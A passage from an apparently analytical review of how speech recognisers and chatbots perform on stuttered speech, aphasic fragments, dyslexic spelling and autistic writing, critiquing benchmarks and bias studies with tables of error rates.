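| SpeechBrain Transformer | yes | 72.60 | 62.13 |

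Canary came first on intended transcripts, with about half the error rate of NVIDIA CTC, which came fifth. On verbatim transcripts, NVIDIA CTC came first. A clinic that needed verbatim transcripts would have missed the best tool if it had chosen by the intended-transcript ranking.

Toyin and colleagues explain the reversal by the way each recogniser turns sound into text. Canary and Whisper are autoregressive, which means that they write one piece of text at a time and base each prediction on the audio and on everything they have written so far:

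P(text | audio) = Π P(pieceᵢ | piece₁ … pieceᵢ₋₁, audio)

After the model has written "and i got", the audio contains another "i". But in the training transcripts, "and i got" is far more likely to continue with "it" than with "i i got it", so the language prior again favours the fluent version, which here happens to be what someone dictating an article would want.

NVIDIA CTC takes its name from connectionist temporal classification. It gives every short slice of audio a label, which is either a piece of text or a blank. Once the recogniser has processed the audio, it predicts each label separately:

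P(labels | audio) = Π P(labelₜ | audio)

The model then merges identical neighbouring labels and deletes the blanks. With "–" for a blank, "b b – b – b i g" becomes "bbbig". The calculation doesn't depend on the text so far, so a repeated sound usually survives as a repeated letter or word. But a prolonged sound, like the "m" in "mmmmilk", gives many consecutive slices the same label, and merging reduces them to a single "m".

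The merging rule may help explain why prolongations had the lowest error rates of any kind of stutter, although Canary, which has no such rule, also had its lowest error rate on them. Toyin and colleagues suggest that a stretched sound is still consistent enough for a model to match it to the right word.

Repeated fragments and repeated groups of syllables were the hardest to transcribe. One speaker said "i had the th the th th therapy". NVIDIA CTC wrote "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi", which is messy but shows where the speaker stuttered. Canary wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", a word error rate of 200% against the intended "i had therapy". It turned the fragments into real words, and a reader who hadn't heard the recording could not recover "therapy".

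The pattern has exceptions. Neither FastConformer nor Wav2Vec2 uses earlier words, but FastConformer did almost equally well on both references and Wav2Vec2 did slightly better on the intended one. SpeechBrain Transformer does use earlier words, but it did better on the verbatim reference. It may have done so only because a recogniser that gets most words wrong looks a little better when the reference is longer.

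Many of the recognisers also differ in size and training data, so the fairest comparison is between NVIDIA Transducer and NVIDIA CTC. They share the same basic design for processing sound and, according to Toyin and colleagues, were trained on largely the same data, but only the Transducer uses earlier words. It was 3.6 points better than CTC on intended transcripts and 11.1 points worse on verbatim ones, which supports the explanation.

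Scoring a transcript by its meaning still requires choosing a reference, and it can give high scores to wrong transcripts. Whisper wrote "20 percent environmental" for "twenty percent environmental", which WER counts as one word wrong in three. BERTScore, the measure of similarity in meaning that Alsayegh and Masood used, correctly rated the two as nearly identical. But it also gave "your your bullet" a score of 0.84 out of 1 as a transcript of "you're a bully".

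### Earlier tests of bias

One of the first problems researchers measured was voice assistants cutting people off. For *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter, and 25 said this happened often or always. The researchers also collected voice commands and dictated messages from 91 people, 53 of whom had taken the survey.

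A voice assistant continuously estimates the probability that the user has finished speaking, and stops listening when the estimate passes a threshold. Apple's standard threshold cut off 3% of commands from the general population. Among 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off an average of 23.8% of commands, and more than half for seven of them. People who had more blocks were cut off more often.

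Lea and colleagues then used recordings from other people who stutter to set higher thresholds. The delay is the median time between the end of speech and the moment the assistant stops listening.

| Threshold | Commands cut off | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Set for mild stuttering | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Set for moderate stuttering | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Set for severe stuttering | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

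A three-second wait after every command works better as a personal setting than as a default, because few people who speak fluently would accept it. Holding down a button while speaking avoids the trade-off. All 27 survey participants who had a device with this feature found it useful, and one wrote, "I don't feel rushed to finish what I need to say."

The recogniser also got 25.4% of words wrong for these 41 people, measured against intended transcripts. Four-fifths of the errors were extra words, often because the recogniser mistook a repeated syllable for a separate word. Giving more weight to likely word sequences and a larger penalty to extra words cut the error rate to 12.4%. Deleting fillers and improbable repetitions from the transcript brought it down to 9.9%. Measured against verbatim transcripts, some of these changes would have counted as new errors.

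In *Lost in Transcription* (a different paper from the subtitle experiment of the same name), Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) compared six speech recognisers on 1,373 real utterances from FluencyBank and on the same sentences read without stuttering by a synthetic voice. The average word error rate was 28.1% for the real speech and 10.5% for the synthetic speech. Whisper did best on both, at 12.1% and 6.3%. Stuttering probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because the synthetic speech also had no background noise or mumbling.

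In a second experiment they added artificial disfluencies to audiobook sentences. Prolongations raised WER the most, from an average of 8% to 47%. Real prolongations caused the least trouble in the test by Toyin and colleagues, and Lea and colleagues found no significant link between prolongations and WER. The artificial ones may have been so much harder to recognise because they stretched a sound to between 5 and 25 times its normal length. Tests with artificial stuttering can evidently mislead researchers about which disfluencies matter.

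### Whisper and different kinds of stutter

Shaomei Wu and Charan Sridhar, who both stutter, ran the one earlier test that used both references. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) drew on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts featuring people who stutter. The clips were already labeled by type of disfluency, but Sridhar relabeled 653 of them, about a quarter. A long "ummmm" can be a stutter or a sign that the speaker is thinking, and the original annotators had often confused the two. Telling them apart means listening for strain in the voice and changes in breathing.

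The table shows the average WER in percent for two versions of Whisper.

| | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent clips | 23.4 | 23.0 |
| Stuttered clips, intended reference | 48.9 | 42.0 |
| Stuttered clips, verbatim reference | 43.5 | 41.4 |

The rate for fluent clips is high because three seconds of speech gives a recogniser very little context. The gap between fluent and stuttered speech is more informative than either rate alone, and it narrowed in the newer version, mainly when measured against the intended reference.

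Part of that progress was removing stutters. When a speaker repeated the "j" in "so just", version 2 wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just" and version 3 wrote "so just". Version 3 was also worse than version 2 at transcribing repeated words. When one speaker said "which is which is terrible which is", version 3 returned "which is terrible which is terrible", which is neither what the speaker said nor a clean version of it.

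Sound repetitions were the hardest type of disfluency for both versions and led to the most invented text. Sridhar and Wu used a method similar to the one in *Careless Whisper*, comparing two runs on each clip and checking suspicious transcripts by hand. The table gives the share of clips with hallucinations.

| | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent clips | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| All stuttered clips | 14% | 2.9% |
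| Clips with sound repetitions | 22.6% | 6.9% |

Some of the invented words were degrading. Version 3 transcribed a stutter on "earth" as "oink oink oink" and one on "lot" as "blah blah blah". An employer reading such a transcript might think it was a joke at the speaker's expense.

The fall from 14% to 2.9% may partly reflect a change of set-up, because the researchers ran version 2 through OpenAI's own service and version 3 through the Hugging Face platform. Their method relies partly on invented text changing from one run to the next, so it would have missed more of it if the second set-up gave more repeatable output.

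### Who wants the repetitions kept?

Sridhar and Wu argue that verbatim transcripts give people who stutter a say in how their speech appears in writing. Teleki and colleagues support a verbatim version of WER for the same reason.

People with aphasia gave a different answer when Mei and colleagues showed them several versions of the same spoken sentence. The longest version kept the speaker's repeated "he", an "um" and a restart of the phrase "they were", while the shortest was "He wanted to, they were having a ball." All six people who answered chose the shortest and strongly agreed that it came closest to what they meant to say.

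The six, who belonged to the small support group that Mei and colleagues surveyed, also qualified their answer. Several wanted to let users choose the transcript's style. Some who were earlier in their recovery, or still in speech therapy, were interested in a fuller transcript as a record of their progress.

People who stutter don't all want the same thing from a transcript either. One participant in the survey by Lea and colleagues complained that in dictated text messages "all my disfluencies are written down", and typed the messages instead. Preferences probably depend at least as much on the purpose of the transcript as on the diagnosis.

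Mei and colleagues also tested whether the style of transcript affects the ranking of commercial services. On speech from people with aphasia, Whisper made significantly fewer errors than Amazon's service when the transcripts were cleaned least, but more when they were cleaned most. The average error rates across all the styles differed by less than two percentage points, compared with the gaps of eight to ten points that Toyin and colleagues found for Canary and NVIDIA CTC.

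Mei and colleagues cleaned the recognisers' output in the same way as the reference before comparing the two. The cleaning removed any "um" that a recogniser had kept, so an unwanted one did not count as an error. Toyin and colleagues left repetitions and fillers in the output, which is closer to what a user sees, because most people read a transcript as the software produced it.

### Choosing the style of transcript

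A recogniser that can write either version would remove the need for two products. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (July 2026), Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger present a method for switching Whisper between the two. They argue that Whisper can already write both kinds of transcript, because its training data contained both, but has no instruction about which to write.

Their evidence for the confusion is that Whisper can give quite different transcripts of the same disfluent recording. When it produced ten candidate transcripts for each disfluent meeting recording, the two most different candidates typically disagreed on about 15% of characters, whereas on clean read speech they hardly differed.

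The switch consists of special tags at the start of the output. Whisper is autoregressive, so everything it writes afterwards depends on those tags. The training has three main steps:

1. Collect recordings with verbatim transcripts, and have GPT-4o write an intended version of each by removing fillers, fragments and repetitions.
2. Pick one version at random for each training example, and put the matching tags in front of it. The same recording can therefore appear with both kinds of transcript.
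3. Train only the new tags and symbols first, with the rest of Whisper frozen, and then train the part of Whisper that writes the text.

Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger measured how well the verbatim setting captured disfluencies with an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision (P) is the share of disfluencies in the output that are really in the recording, and recall (R) is the share of those in the recording that appear in the output:

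F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| | English F1 | German F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Whisper | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Only the new tags and symbols trained | 53.0% | 78.9% |
| Text-writing part trained too | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| Text-writing part trained, no tags | 80.7% | 60.1% |

The second row is the best evidence that Whisper already had the ability. Training 27 new symbols, while leaving the 764 million existing parameters unchanged, raised the German score from about 10% to 79%, even though none of the verbatim training speech was German. A developer might therefore be able to offer the switch in languages without large collections of verbatim transcripts, though German is close to English and well represented in Whisper's training.

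Transcript cleaning also improved. The English word error rate was 9.4% with the intended setting, compared with 14.2% for ordinary Whisper, and 4.0% with the verbatim setting, compared with 10.9%.

These results also limit Toyin and colleagues' explanation for their rankings. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger produced either kind of transcript with the same decoding method. In another experiment, they varied the share of verbatim transcripts in the training data. At 10%, Whisper captured almost no disfluencies without tags and about 80% with them. An autoregressive recogniser may tend to produce fluent text, but training can overcome this.

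The method can also work in reverse, with the model using a recording to add disfluencies to a clean transcript where they occurred. A speaker could correct the names and technical terms in the clean transcript once, then produce a verbatim copy without correcting them again. In a test on meetings with rare words, the model reproduced 96.1% of those words when it had the clean transcript, compared with 6.8% when it had only the recording.

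It is not yet known whether the switch works well for people who stutter. Tests of it used sentences with planned disfluencies, and used FluencyBank only to check how accurately the model timed each word. For words broken off partway, as in "li-like", the model's F1 was only 43.2% in English. It wrote something in the right place 95.4% of the time, but often not as a hyphenated fragment. This weakness would matter a good deal, because 58.6% of utterances by the speakers with moderate and severe stutters recorded by Lea and colleagues contained a repeated part of a word.

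### Does a spoken chatbot still answer correctly?

A chatbot user may never see the transcript of their speech. If someone asks "What is the ca-ca-capital of France?", the transcript can keep or omit the repeated syllables, as long as the language model can work out the question and answer "Paris".

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *VOCALBENCH-DF*, tested this with 22 speech language models and a chain of Whisper and GPT-4o. They took 2,300 factual questions, had a synthetic voice read them fluently, and then made disfluent versions. The main measure was relative accuracy:

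relative accuracy = accuracy on the altered questions / accuracy on the fluent questions

A score of 1 means the changes made no difference, not that the answers were right. A chatbot that answers one question in ten correctly, whether the speech is fluent or disfluent, scores 1.

The relative scores averaged 0.82 for the speech language models and 0.95 for the chain. Kimi-Audio, one of the speech language models, scored 0.98, but it answered only 45.5% of the fluent questions correctly, so its score works out to about 45% of the disfluent ones. The chain fell from 60.7% to about 58%, so most users would be better off with it than with Kimi-Audio, despite its lower relative score.

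Liu and colleagues also give a human score of 0.97 and conclude that speech models lag far behind people. But the human and model scores measure different things. Student raters listened to a tenth of the recordings and scored whether the meaning came through as 1, 0.5 or 0, without having to answer the questions. Their score shows that the recordings were understandable, which makes the models' failures more significant, but the 0.15 gap doesn't measure how far the models lag behind people.

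The averages also combine nine very different conditions. Three of them (white noise, background music and other people talking) have nothing to do with how the user speaks. The table lists the three conditions closest to stuttering separately.

| System | Accuracy on fluent questions | Repetitions | Fillers | Pauses | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with GPT-4o | 60.7% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
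| GPT-4o-audio | 61.7% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 60.7% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Kimi-Audio | 45.5% | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 30.9% | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Average of the 22 speech models | not given | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o-audio scored highest on repetitions, clearly above the chain. Its overall average is lower only because it scored 0.20 in white noise. Someone who stutters and lives in a quiet flat would have chosen the wrong system by comparing the averages. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores don't show how well current products perform.

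Another condition, "restart", put about 30 to 60 seconds of irrelevant talk before the question. Many models scored below 0.3 on it, others scored around 0.9 or higher, and none fell in between. Liu and colleagues think the weaker models focus on the irrelevant opening. Some may never have received the question, because several of them process sound with a component from Whisper, which handles 30 seconds at a time. In either case, this condition has little to do with stuttering, and it lowers the average considerably.

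### Repeated sounds are harder than repeated words

Repeating whole words hardly affected the speech models, whose relative accuracy averaged 0.95. Repeating the first sound of a word lowered it to 0.72, and repeating sounds anywhere in a word lowered it to 0.65. A repetition in the middle of a word splits it, whereas a repeated first sound leaves the rest of the word intact.

This agrees with what Sridhar and Wu found in real speech, where sound repetitions caused more errors and hallucinations than word repetitions did. A benchmark that simulates stuttering by repeating whole words will therefore miss most of the problem.

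Liu and colleagues also swapped the speech recogniser in the chain. Whisper gave better results for fluent questions and for those with pauses or noise. But when sound repetition was severe, GPT-4o did better with Wav2Vec, a recogniser that doesn't use the words it has already transcribed. The figures below are relative accuracy for the most severe setting.

| Type of disfluency | Wav2Vec with GPT-4o | Whisper with GPT-4o |
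|---|---|---|
| First sound repeated | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Any sound repeated | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Pauses | 0.66 | 0.88 |

With any sound repeated, the Wav2Vec chain answered about 40% of questions correctly and the Whisper chain about 35%, even though Whisper had the better starting point. This is probably because a messy transcript such as "ca ca capital" still contains the word, and GPT-4o can find it. The tidiest transcript therefore isn't necessarily the most useful one for a chatbot. When the recogniser turns the fragments into other real words, as Canary did with "therapy", the language model has much less information about what was said.

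### Synthetic stuttering and real speakers

Liu and colleagues cite Parkinson's disease and stroke as reasons for their test, but nobody with either condition or a stutter took part. To simulate repetitions and fillers, software added sounds or words to the written question, and a synthetic voice read out the result. To simulate pauses, the software inserted silences of up to 0.9 seconds. The test measures how models respond to these particular changes in otherwise clear speech, so it can't show how often they would fail a person whose stutter also brings strain, changes in breathing and much longer blocks.

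Every model also received the complete recording, so none had to detect when the speaker had finished, as an assistant must in a live conversation. Lea and colleagues found that errors in this step alone spoiled almost a quarter of commands from people with moderate or severe stutters. A chatbot could therefore score 0.99 for pauses in the benchmark and still cut users off.

Lea and colleagues' own recordings provide some evidence from real speakers. The researchers counted wrong words and also checked whether the assistant would have correctly identified what the person wanted it to do. The table gives the average error rates before any of their improvements.

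| Stutter | Speakers | Words wrong | Commands misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Moderate | 44 | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Severe | 22 | 49.2% | 18.4% |

For people with severe stutters, the recogniser made about one error for every two words, but the assistant still interpreted four commands in five correctly. Many of the errors were extra words, which often leave the command intact. A voice assistant also has a limited set of actions, so the words "timer" and "five" may be enough. The possible meanings of an open question to a chatbot are less limited, and a misrecognised name can change the whole answer.

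Recent work with real stuttered speech still tends to score the transcript. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) presents a system in which several AI agents repair transcripts, and tests it on FluencyBank and on 70 hours of stuttered Mandarin. It compares the repaired text with a reference, using measures that include similarity in meaning. The researchers excluded 128 of FluencyBank's 245 recordings, which were conversations between children and adults, because the utterances were short or fragmented. Requests to a voice assistant are usually short too, with a median of six words in the recordings by Lea and colleagues.

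A better test of chatbots would have people who stutter ask their own questions aloud, with the chatbot set to stop listening automatically. Researchers could then count how many questions it answered correctly on the first attempt and how often speakers had to start again.

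## Experiments on written language: autistic expression, spelling errors and disclosed disability

Typing to a chatbot avoids the errors of speech recognition, but some people write in ways that are rare in a model's training data. Suppose a man with aphasia types "Tuesday hospital bus how". Researchers could test whether a chatbot understands that he wants to take a bus to the hospital on Tuesday, whether it can write a message in his style, and whether its answers change when he says that he has aphasia. A chatbot might understand his message but advise him to stay at home because he is disabled, so a good result on one test doesn't reliably predict good results on the others.

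### Misspelled words

In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) review extensive evidence that misspellings lower the performance of language software in tasks such as translation, though much of that evidence concerns older systems. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises tests in which GPT-4 was the most robust model and came close to human readers. But *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), which imitates slips on real keyboards in several languages, reports that small and large models both did noticeably worse, and that adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

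Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found much greater tolerance of spelling errors in a system that scores students' answers. Each student reads about a difficult situation, such as two friends clashing over how to run a group project, and writes a short response. The system uses GPT-5 models to look for relevant features, such as a sensible way to settle the conflict, and converts them into a score from 1 to 5. Spelling isn't supposed to affect the score.

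Walsh and Ivan randomly replaced, deleted or inserted characters in 545 answers. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that every letter had the same independent chance of being edited.

| Characters altered | Average score | Five-letter words with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 0% |
| 10% | 3.21 | 41% |
| 20% | 3.08 | 67% |
| 30% | 2.98 | 83% |
| 40% | 2.24 | 92% |
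| 50% | 1.70 | 97% |

At a 30% error rate, "spelling errors" became "speloiVg errgprs", yet the average score was only 0.13 points lower than with no errors. Scores fell steeply only when the text was close to random letters.

The task probably explains part of this tolerance. The answers averaged 54 words, and the system was looking for general ideas, so it could miss a few words and still find them. Errors matter more in a sum or a train time. In an example from the multilingual study, typos in a question stop a model from reaching the correct answer, 500. A four-word message from someone who finds typing difficult also provides little context to make the meaning clear.

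Some students' scores could have risen while others fell, which the averages would not show. Walsh and Ivan also work for the company that runs the assessment, and they tested only its system. Still, they cite earlier research in which human markers gave quite different scores to texts with and without spelling errors. A student who spells badly might get a fairer score from this system than from a person.

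Simple language also had little effect on the system's scoring. When GPT-5 mini rewrote the answers to lower their average reading level from US grade 10.5 to grade 4.7, the score fell from 3.11 to 3.00. The rewritten sentences were grammatical, though, so this doesn't show how the system would score the English of a Deaf signer who leaves out "is" and "the".

### Dyslexic spelling

Random typos are a poor imitation of dyslexic spelling. *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* (2015) draws on 2,654 errors from English texts by children with dyslexia and 1,171 from Spanish ones. According to the paper, these errors differ from ordinary spelling mistakes and reflect the writer's particular difficulties. One child wrote "warnment" for "warning", replacing one real suffix with another, which random edits would almost never do.

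Walsh and Ivan regard their random errors as a worst case because such errors follow no pattern. Research on human reading offers some support for this. *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019) argues that a natural error such as "inocent" should be easier to read than "innocetn" because it still looks like an English word. This resemblance might also help a language model.

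But a natural error can also produce a real word that the writer didn't intend. Someone who writes "I want to sale my boat" might mean "sell" or "sail", which call for different advice. A random typo usually produces a non-word, which at least shows that something is wrong. Asking the writer to check the model's interpretation may not be enough, since people with dyslexia often don't consciously notice errors as they read, according to the 2015 paper.

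*Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023) includes a test in which specialised models correct Icelandic texts written by people with dyslexia, and researchers compare the results with corrections made by hand. Some of the hand corrections also rephrase the sentence, which the researchers didn't expect a model to copy, so a good correction can receive a lower score.

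This still measures spelling correction. A chatbot could answer a question correctly without fixing any of the errors in it, or fix the spelling but change the meaning. To test understanding, researchers could collect questions from dyslexic adults, ask each writer what they meant, and compare how the chatbot answers the original and corrected versions.

### Fragments from people with Broca's aphasia

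In aphasic writing and speech, whole words may be missing. Van Vaals, Matusevych and Tsiwah (2024), in *Generating Completions for Fragmented Broca's Aphasic Sentences Using Large Language Models*, trained models to fill them in. They had too little real aphasic speech for training, so they used rules to damage ordinary sentences, deleting 70% of articles, prepositions and particles and half of all adjectives, adverbs and verbs, and sometimes switching nouns between singular and plural. "That band had sung that very night" became "Band have very night."

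The researchers then fine-tuned four models, with between 220 million and 3 billion parameters, to restore the original sentences. The models did fairly well on artificial fragments, with an average similarity in meaning of about 0.88 out of 1. The table shows how two of the models completed some real utterances from AphasiaBank.

| Speaker's words | Model | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| "Because kid in here." | FLAN-T5-XL | "Because the kid is in here." |
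| "I know say." | FLAN-T5-XL | "I know what to say." |
| "I know say." | T5-Base | no change |
| "And he is." | FLAN-T5-XL | "And he is not." |
| "And peanut butter is." | T5-Base | "And peanut butter is not." |
| "I do it." | FLAN-T5-XL | "I do not do it." |

Changing "I do it" to "I do not do it" is worse than leaving the sentence alone. The training data probably encouraged this error. In one example, the rules shortened "does not sound" to "do sound", so a model that learned to reverse such changes would learn that "not" is often missing.

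The artificial fragments also weren't very realistic. A simple classifier could tell them from real aphasic sentences 83% of the time, about as easily as it could tell real aphasic sentences from ordinary speech (80%). A high score on artificial fragments is therefore weak evidence of good performance on real ones.

Van Vaals and colleagues had no correct answers for the real utterances, so they could only inspect the completions. They note that "He book table" could mean that he put the book on the table, took it from the table or wants it there. They suggest asking native English speakers to write reference completions. These would show what most people would guess the speaker meant, but only the speaker knows the intended meaning.

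The models were small and are now old. A current chatbot would write more natural sentences, but a fluent wrong guess is harder to notice. Given "He book table", a good chatbot would offer two or three readings, or ask a question the person could answer with one word.

### Language used among autistic people

A model can also misunderstand a grammatical sentence because it lacks knowledge of the writer's community. AUTALIC is a collection of 2,400 Reddit sentences that trained annotators labelled as ableist or not ableist towards autistic people. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters label most of these sentences, and compared the models' labels with human judgements.

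The models often labelled "aspie" as ableist even when autistic people used it to describe themselves. The term is controversial, but some people use it affectionately or as a joke. The models also failed to flag sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, even after the researchers gave them 58 examples of such language that people had labelled anti-autistic. A moderation tool that made these errors could remove an autistic person's own post and leave up a demeaning one.

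In one sentence, the writer compared talking with neurotypical people to a game of chess with an invisible colour. Only Gemma-2 identified the comparison as figurative. DeepSeek's explanation was that the sentence "normalizes autism by comparing it to invisibility".

*Beyond Keywords* concludes that the models relied on particular words, while people considered the speaker and the context. The labels support this conclusion better than the explanations do, because the prompt limited each explanation to fewer than five words. The human standard was also narrow, consisting of 283 sentences on which two autistic graduate students fully agreed, so it leaves out many of the hardest cases.

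Rizvi and colleagues give a similar example in their 2026 study. Someone on Reddit asked "Was autism speak good back in the day", referring to the organisation Autism Speaks, and a Mistral model took this as a question about how autistic people talk. A larger current model might well recognise the name. The researchers examined only 15 sentences closely, so the example illustrates a kind of error but doesn't show how common it is.

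### Rewriting a sentence "as an autistic person"

The main experiment in that 2026 study tested imitation. The researchers asked models to rewrite 2,120 Reddit sentences from AUTALIC, once as an autistic person writing for autistic readers and once as a neurotypical person writing for neurotypical readers, changing the voice but keeping the meaning. They excluded three of their ten models, mostly because of invalid or invented output. The other seven, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, produced 13,274 valid pairs.

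To see how much each rewrite changed the wording, Rizvi and colleagues used ROUGE-1, which combines the share of the rewrite's words that appear in the original (P) with the share of the original's words that appear in the rewrite (R):

ROUGE-1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the original is "I hate small talk at work" and the rewrite is "I hate office small talk". The two sentences share four words, out of six in the original and five in the rewrite, which gives a score of 0.73.

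Neurotypical rewrites scored 0.019 higher on average, so they stayed slightly closer to the original wording. For an original and a rewrite of twenty words each, the difference amounts to less than half a word. The effect size was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means neither version tended to be closer. With so many pairs, even a difference this small is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions did not differ significantly in how well they preserved the meaning.

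Many outputs weren't really rewrites, which makes the scores hard to interpret because a strange style and a missing answer can't be told apart by ROUGE-1 alone. Gemma 3 and the larger DeepSeek-R1 model often described the task or announced a rewrite without providing one. Dolphin Mistral invented content, with polite social encounters for the neurotypical version and grievances for the autistic one. The prompt may have contributed to these problems, because it also included instructions to explain the reasoning and save everything in an Excel file. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the prompt's effect from the effects of training.

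Their claim that most models wrote nearly identical text for both personas is too strong, because the average similarity between the two versions was 0.66, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The highest figure, 0.991, came from a model they had excluded from the main analysis. Mistral NeMo scored 0.859, which is hard to reconcile with their report that it left only the autistic version blank.

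### Who wrote the original sentences?

Rizvi and colleagues call the original sentences autistic discourse, but they come from AUTALIC, a collection for studying anti-autistic language. Some sentences clearly come from autistic people, such as one about a mother who denies the writer's autism. Others use phrases such as "low-functioning autists". The labels record whether a sentence is ableist, not whether its author is autistic.

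This affects how to interpret the difference in ROUGE-1. If an autistic person wrote the sentence, a good autistic rewrite should change very little, so a low score suggests distortion. A low score could be a sign of success if a hostile outsider wrote it, because a convincing autistic version should then change a great deal. The overall average mixes the two cases.

Nobody asked autistic readers whether the rewrites sounded authentic either. The study's two autistic annotators judged only whether sentences were ableist. The experiment is good evidence that these small models handled the task badly, but it is only weak evidence about how they represent autistic writing.

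### Is alignment training to blame?

Rizvi and colleagues attribute the failures to safety alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable answers. This often includes preference training, which could plausibly flatten unusual styles. They argue that this happened here, since the types of failure clustered by training method rather than model size.

The clusters are too small to show this. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 shared one type of failure, although they are in different training categories in the study. Each of the other two types had a single model as its main example. One of those was Dolphin Mistral, an "uncensored" model that its developer had fine-tuned to refuse less, and it still produced stereotypes. The models also came from several developers and had different training data and randomness settings.

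A fair test would compare the same model before and after alignment training, using messages written by autistic volunteers. Some developers publish both versions, so outside researchers could run this test. The models would need to continue the messages instead of rewriting them, because a model without alignment training often doesn't follow instructions.

### Imitation based on real speakers

Instructing a model to "be autistic" relies on whatever its training data contained about autistic people. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, based on transcripts of people with aphasia. The researchers ran retellings of *Cinderella* from AphasiaBank through language models and recorded the models' internal activity, the numbers that they compute while processing text. They then calculated a difference:

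v = average activity for speakers with a given type of aphasia − average activity for speakers without aphasia

When the researchers added the difference for Wernicke's aphasia to Qwen3.5-9B's activity, the model told a *Cinderella* story that was fluent but irrelevant, much as a person with Wernicke's aphasia might. In another experiment, they switched off selected parts of Llama-2-7B, and its story became fragmented, as in Broca's aphasia.

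The first result suggests that the models' internal activity contains information about aphasic style, which might help with detecting aphasia. It doesn't show that a model can recover what a particular speaker meant, since a person can recognise a foreign accent without understanding the words. The aim was to learn how language models are organised, so nobody tested whether the method could help someone with aphasia communicate.

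### What changes when a user mentions a disability

Disclosure tests usually change a fact about the user and leave the writing alone. Four versions of the hospital question show what this misses.

| | No disability mentioned | Disability mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard writing | "How do I get to the hospital by bus on Tuesday?" | "I have aphasia. How do I get to the hospital by bus on Tuesday?" |
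| The man's own writing | "Tuesday hospital bus how" | "Have aphasia. Tuesday hospital bus how" |

Comparing the columns shows how disclosure affects the answer, and comparing the rows shows how well the chatbot handles the man's writing. The main studies of disclosure use only the top row, with fluent questions that language models wrote or helped to write. A chatbot could answer both fluent questions equally well and still misunderstand the message he wrote himself. The bottom row would also show whether disclosure helps, for instance by prompting the chatbot to check what he meant.

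### Advice to autistic users

Wohn and colleagues found that models more often advised autistic users to avoid social events and romance. They started with 12 common stereotypes. For each one, six models wrote 120 versions of a dilemma, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. The researchers then compared the advice given with and without a statement such as "I am autistic".

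Disclosing autism changed the models' advice most on social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining them 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% when they didn't. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Advice on other topics barely changed, including whether to be honest with a friend. The shift was statistically significant in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

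The study measures each shift as a relative gap:

gap = |P(disclosed) − P(not disclosed)| / the larger of the two

where P is how often the model recommended a given option. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and social invitations, the gap is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4 = 0.79. But a rise from 5% to 10% gives a gap of 0.5, even though it changes the advice for only one user in twenty. The percentages are therefore a better guide to how much users would notice.

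To find out whether the models were relying on stereotypes about autistic users, the researchers also tested statements about the traits themselves, such as "I have poor social skills". The effects of disclosing autism correlated only weakly with the effects of these statements, with averages between 0.01 and 0.33. In the dating dilemmas, for example, the stereotype didn't explain well how disclosure changed the advice. Some of the change may come from the models generally being more cautious when a user mentions a disability.

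Some of the 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed found cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilising. An exhausted person may be glad to hear that it's fine to go home, but the same answer would poorly serve someone who is lonely and wants to make friends. Whether an answer fits what the user wants is a better standard than whether everyone gets the same advice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages don't describe current chatbots.

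### Simulated autistic characters and the double empathy problem

Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, looked for assumptions about autism in simulated conversations. GPT-4o-mini played four characters working together on a task. The researchers designated each character as the autistic one in turn and ran each arrangement 30 times. After every conversation, they asked all four characters a set of questions.

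The answers tended to portray the autistic character as the one who struggled and didn't fit in, and the others as responsible for making allowances. Park and colleagues conclude that the model's answers reflect an assumption that autistic people are socially dependent.

They propose replacing this assumption with the double empathy problem, the idea that autistic and non-autistic people both have difficulty understanding each other because their communication styles differ. *NeuroWise* (2026) summarises evidence that non-autistic people often struggle to interpret what autistic people intend, and that conversations between autistic people typically go more smoothly. If an autistic employee writes "This plan won't work" and a colleague feels insulted, a chatbot that assumed a deficit would teach the employee to soften the message. One that followed the double empathy view could also suggest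 that the colleague take it as a comment on the plan.

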